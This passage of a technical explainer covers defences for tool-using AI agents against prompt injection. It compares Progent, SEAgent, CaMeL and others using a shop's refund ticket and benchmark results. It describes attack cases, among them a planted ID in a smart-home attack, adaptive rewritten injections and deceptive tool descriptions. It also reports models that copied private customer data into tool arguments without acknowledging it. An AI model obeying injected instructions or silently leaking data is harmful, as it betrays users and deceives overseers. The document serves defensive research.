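Internal services also have to check their callers, even when every caller is on the company network. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observe that the language model in such attacks usually carries the attacker's influence to a service that was already missing a check, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. The admin API has to check which program is calling, whether that program may look up accounts at all, and whether it may look up the requested account.

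A check in the caller's software is not enough. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, warns that a logged-in user can bypass such a check by intercepting and altering the request. It recommends role-based access controls on the tool servers. The shop can test its services by confirming that each one rejects two calls from the agent's machine, one with no credential and one with the wrong program's credential.

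### Systems that check one call at a time

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces rules much like those for ticket 4711. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks any that matches none.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is useful because a task can turn out to need another tool, but it also gives an attacker a way to loosen the rules. Progent therefore runs each proposed change through an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change takes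 effect automatically only when

> *A(P*<sub>new</sub>*)* ⊆ *A(P*<sub>old</sub>*)*

Lowering the refund limit from £50 to £30 meets this condition, but raising it to £500 requires approval, even if text in the ticket has completely misled the model that proposed the change. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement because the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

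*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results might cause an update to relax Progent's rules. The solver addresses this as long as someone examines the expansions. The paper also objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent checks only tool calls. The solver can't help with either problem. It compares each policy with the one before it, so if the first policy mistakenly allows a £500 refund, every later policy can allow it too.

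#### AgentBound and AgenTRIM

*AgentBound* (2025) puts the check around a tool server. The server declares the general capabilities it needs in a file called an AgentManifest, and AgentBox stops it from using anything else on the machine. The shop's ticket tool server could declare a connection to the helpdesk and no access to files. An attacker who took it over could then post replies but could not read other programs' keys. AgentBound would still let a £500 refund through if the server had declared a connection to billing.

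A rule about a tool also depends on the tool's description, which may be vague, out of date or deliberately false. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM works out what each tool does from its code and records of its use, then filters the agent's tools at runtime on that basis. For example, if a tool described as a parcel lookup could also send email, the shop would want to know before writing a rule that allowed the tool.

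Misleading descriptions also caused most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents with tools. The attackers' tools closely resembled legitimate ones in name and description, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

### When two permitted calls leak a record

The shop's policy may have to allow the agent to read a customer record and to post a reply. Together, these two calls can leak private data to the author of a ticket, but a check that evaluates each call separately will allow both.

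Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels that stay with data as it moves. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, and an integrity label records whether to trust the data's source. In the shop, the customer record would be labeled private and the complaint untrusted. When the agent tries to post a reply after reading the record, the check blocks it because private data could reach an outsider.

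#### SEAgent

SEAgent, the defence in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, builds its graph of calls as the agent works and compares the paths in it with a list of rules. Each tool has five labels, covering what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive that action is, whether it returns personal data and whether its results are trustworthy. Adapted to the shop, one of SEAgent's sample rules would be:

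```text
refuse  if   a tool returned sensitive personal data
        and  the agent later posts a reply
```

SEAgent treats everything the agent does after reading the record as possibly affected by it. To limit the resulting false alarms, SEAgent clears the graph after each user request. If the agent reuses an earlier result, SEAgent restores the part of the graph related to that result.

Another sample rule shows how labels can block legitimate work. It blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change once the agent has read untrusted external content. A refund is a sensitive change, and the agent always reads the complaint first, so the rule would block the legitimate £30 refund along with the £500 one. The rule about personal data would also stop the agent from confirming a customer's own delivery address to that customer. The shop could avoid this with more precise labels that record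 whose data it is, but it would then have to verify who wrote the ticket.

Relabelling a source as trusted removes false alarms, but it can also remove the protection. In tests on legitimate tasks, SEAgent produced two false alarms, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. The SEAgent paper suggests marking Wikipedia as trusted in real use, which is a poor idea because almost anyone can edit the site. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, which is less safe than Progent's default because it leaves open any path that nobody thought of.

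Labels on individual paths also don't stop an agent from reading one harmless detail from each of 500 customer records and building a list that nobody meant it to have. Surapani and colleagues found no type of mechanism that limits how much information an agent may gather over a whole task.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that receives only the user's request and writes the plan, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each call. The plan is a small program in a restricted form of Python.

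For ticket 4711, the privileged model might plan to read the ticket, look up the linked order and issue a refund. The quarantined model would then extract the amount from the complaint. If the complaint also contains an instruction to delete an account, the agent won't delete it, because the plan has no such step. The amount is labelled as coming from the ticket, and the policy can refuse the refund if the amount is above £50.

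The values passed to tools remain the weak point. The SEAgent paper describes an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to that message. CaMeL carried out the steps it had planned and gave the attacker access. The plan controlled which tools the agent called, but nothing checked the ID against a source the attacker could not write to.

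### Results on AgentDojo, and a retest with attackers who adapt

Most of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings (banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack) and plants hostile instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses it because the agent has to run tools that change something. Ordinary software then checks the outcome, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the agent only claims to have sent money.

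AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed, handwritten text, so a defence can do well by recognising the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote the hostile text over six rounds, and its only feedback was each version's success rate.

| System | Test and agent model | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Effect on legitimate tasks |
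|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, fixed attack, GPT-4o (2025) | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Adaptive attack, GPT-4o-mini (2026) | 52.4% | 7.7% | At most 7 points fewer completed, across models |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo, fixed attack (2026) | 39.1% | 0% | Measured on other benchmarks |
| CaMeL | Adaptive attack, several models (2026) | 52.4% on GPT-4o-mini | Most effective defence overall | Largest loss on four of five models |

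In the retest, attack success rates rose much more for filters that try to recognise hostile text. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The success rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Progent's rate did not rise in the same way, but 7.7% of attacks still succeeded. DRIFT also restricts which tools an agent may call, but it relies partly on a language model to judge suspicious text, and the success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

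These figures are weak evidence about the newest models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models often resist the fixed attack without any defence. The attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence would appear effective on that model. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports the same problem in testing permissions with live models, because a model may never attempt the forbidden call. The retest's attacker was also fairly weak. Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers who knew exactly how a defence worked got past many published defences more than 90% of the time. AgentBound, AgenTRIM and SEAgent were not among the ten defences they retested.

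Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it usually reduced task completion more than any other defence. Their retest is the better guide for a team choosing a system now, since it covers several models and compares CaMeL with other defences under the same conditions. But Ma and colleagues set up the defences themselves, and better-tuned policies might reduce the loss.

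SEAgent's 0% doesn't show that it can still complete legitimate tasks, because a system that refuses every payment would also score 0%. Its developers measured task success on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, where SEAgent averaged 68.3% correct calls against 73.0% for an unprotected agent. They call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools the score fell from 74% to 50%. The rule check took 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate test, but the component that manages the agent's memory raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

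#### Vague requests are harder to protect

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests named the action and every detail, some named the action but left details such as the amount to a document, and some told the agent to do whatever a document said. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the most open tasks and in 43% to 64% of the others. PIGuard let adaptive attacks through in 54.2% of the most open tasks and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. When the user asks the agent to follow a document, a hostile instruction in it can look like ordinary content.

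Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% in all three groups. On the most open tasks, they often allowed only tools that read data, so the attacker had nothing useful to call. The same restriction can leave the user's task unfinished. DRIFT reduced the task completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The request for ticket 4711 belongs in the middle group because the worker specified a refund but let the complaint determine the amount. If she had written "do whatever the customer asks", the shop would have had no limit to enforce.

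### Private data in an ordinary argument

A call can go to the right service, for the right purpose, and still contain data that the service should not receive. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that permissions for individual calls can't catch this, because the private data is sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. In the shop, a courier's website might say that parcel enquiries must include the customer's date of birth. The agent is allowed to call the courier's tracking tool, which has a free-text field for notes, so it could send the date of birth there in a permitted call.

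In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leak by asking five models to draft a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in the context. They varied how insistently a memo claimed that the offer had to include these details. The mildest version had no memo, only empty fields for the data. The system's own rules ranged from no visible restriction to a strict ban that took precedence over any memo. The table gives the number of sessions in which a model copied at least one private detail into the tool's arguments.

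| Privacy rule in the prompt | Two DeepSeek V4 models | Three Claude models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 14 of 30 |
| Strict ban that overrides memos | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 30 |

A stricter rule solved the problem for the DeepSeek models in this test but made almost no difference to the Claude models. A developer who had tested the rule only on DeepSeek would have had a false sense of security after switching to Claude. When a model leaked, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four details.

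The test was too small to rank the models, because each combination of model, rule and memo ran once and some answers were unreadable. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared safest, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its answers contained arguments that the researchers could check. They captured the calls locally, so no data left the test system.

The check has to examine the arguments of each tool call, not just what the model writes to the user. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and their answers in those sessions never mentioned making an exception to the rule. Dong and colleagues propose deciding separately for each piece of data whether to allow it, based on its source, the purpose of the call, the recipient and the field that contains it. The tracking number could then go to the courier in the tracking field, but a date of birth in the notes field would stop the call.

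A program that looks for exact values can still miss data in another form. A model might choose a luxury product because it read that the customer earns $275,000. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in two DeepSeek models and did not find it, but an agent that summarises a complaint for a courier could easily reword a private detail.

### What a human approver has to see

Some decisions don't fit a rule written in advance. Suppose the customer in ticket 4711 sends a photo of a broken £80 lamp. The refund is above the worker's £50 limit for the task but below the shop's £100 limit for agents, so the orchestrator refuses it and asks her.

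A prompt that says only "Allow this action?" gives her no way to judge the refund. Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, the service, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the authority already granted. It should also let her do more than say yes or no. For the lamp, that might look like this:

```text
Refund above your limit

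Amount:         £80 (your limit for this task is £50)
Order:          A-20931, linked to ticket 4711
Paid to:        the card used for the order
Amount from:    text written by the customer
Data sent:      order number and amount

Refuse  |  Change the amount  |  Approve once
```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the call itself and the log. If the model wrote the explanation, text in the complaint could influence what the worker reads before she decides.

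Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reads proceed with a log entry, and ask the owner again before payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Applied literally, this would be a heavy burden for a support team, since every reply to a ticket is a message to an outsider. A worker with 50 tickets a day would see at least 50 prompts. Approving refunds below a set limit in advance, such as £50 per order, would spare her most refund prompts.

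The usual worry is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to accept them without reading. Surapani and colleagues consider this likely but don't measure it, and they call the right number of prompts an unresolved research question. The simulation of MiniScope's prompts doesn't measure fatigue either, because no real people took part.

Progent's results on AgentDojo are more encouraging. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, while 1.0% succeeded when the system approved everything automatically. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, but that figure doesn't show how many prompts a reviewer would get per day. A reviewer in a security experiment is also probably more alert than a support worker on her fortieth ticket. The difference between 0% and 1.0% comes from tests with a fixed attack, which leaves little for a reviewer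 to catch.

Permanent approvals need particular care. SEAgent lets a user choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds an exception that overrides its other rules. This kind of approval exposed the Wi-Fi password in Okta's Keychain test. The shop could omit that option for payments and have billing enforce the £100 ceiling whatever the worker clicks.
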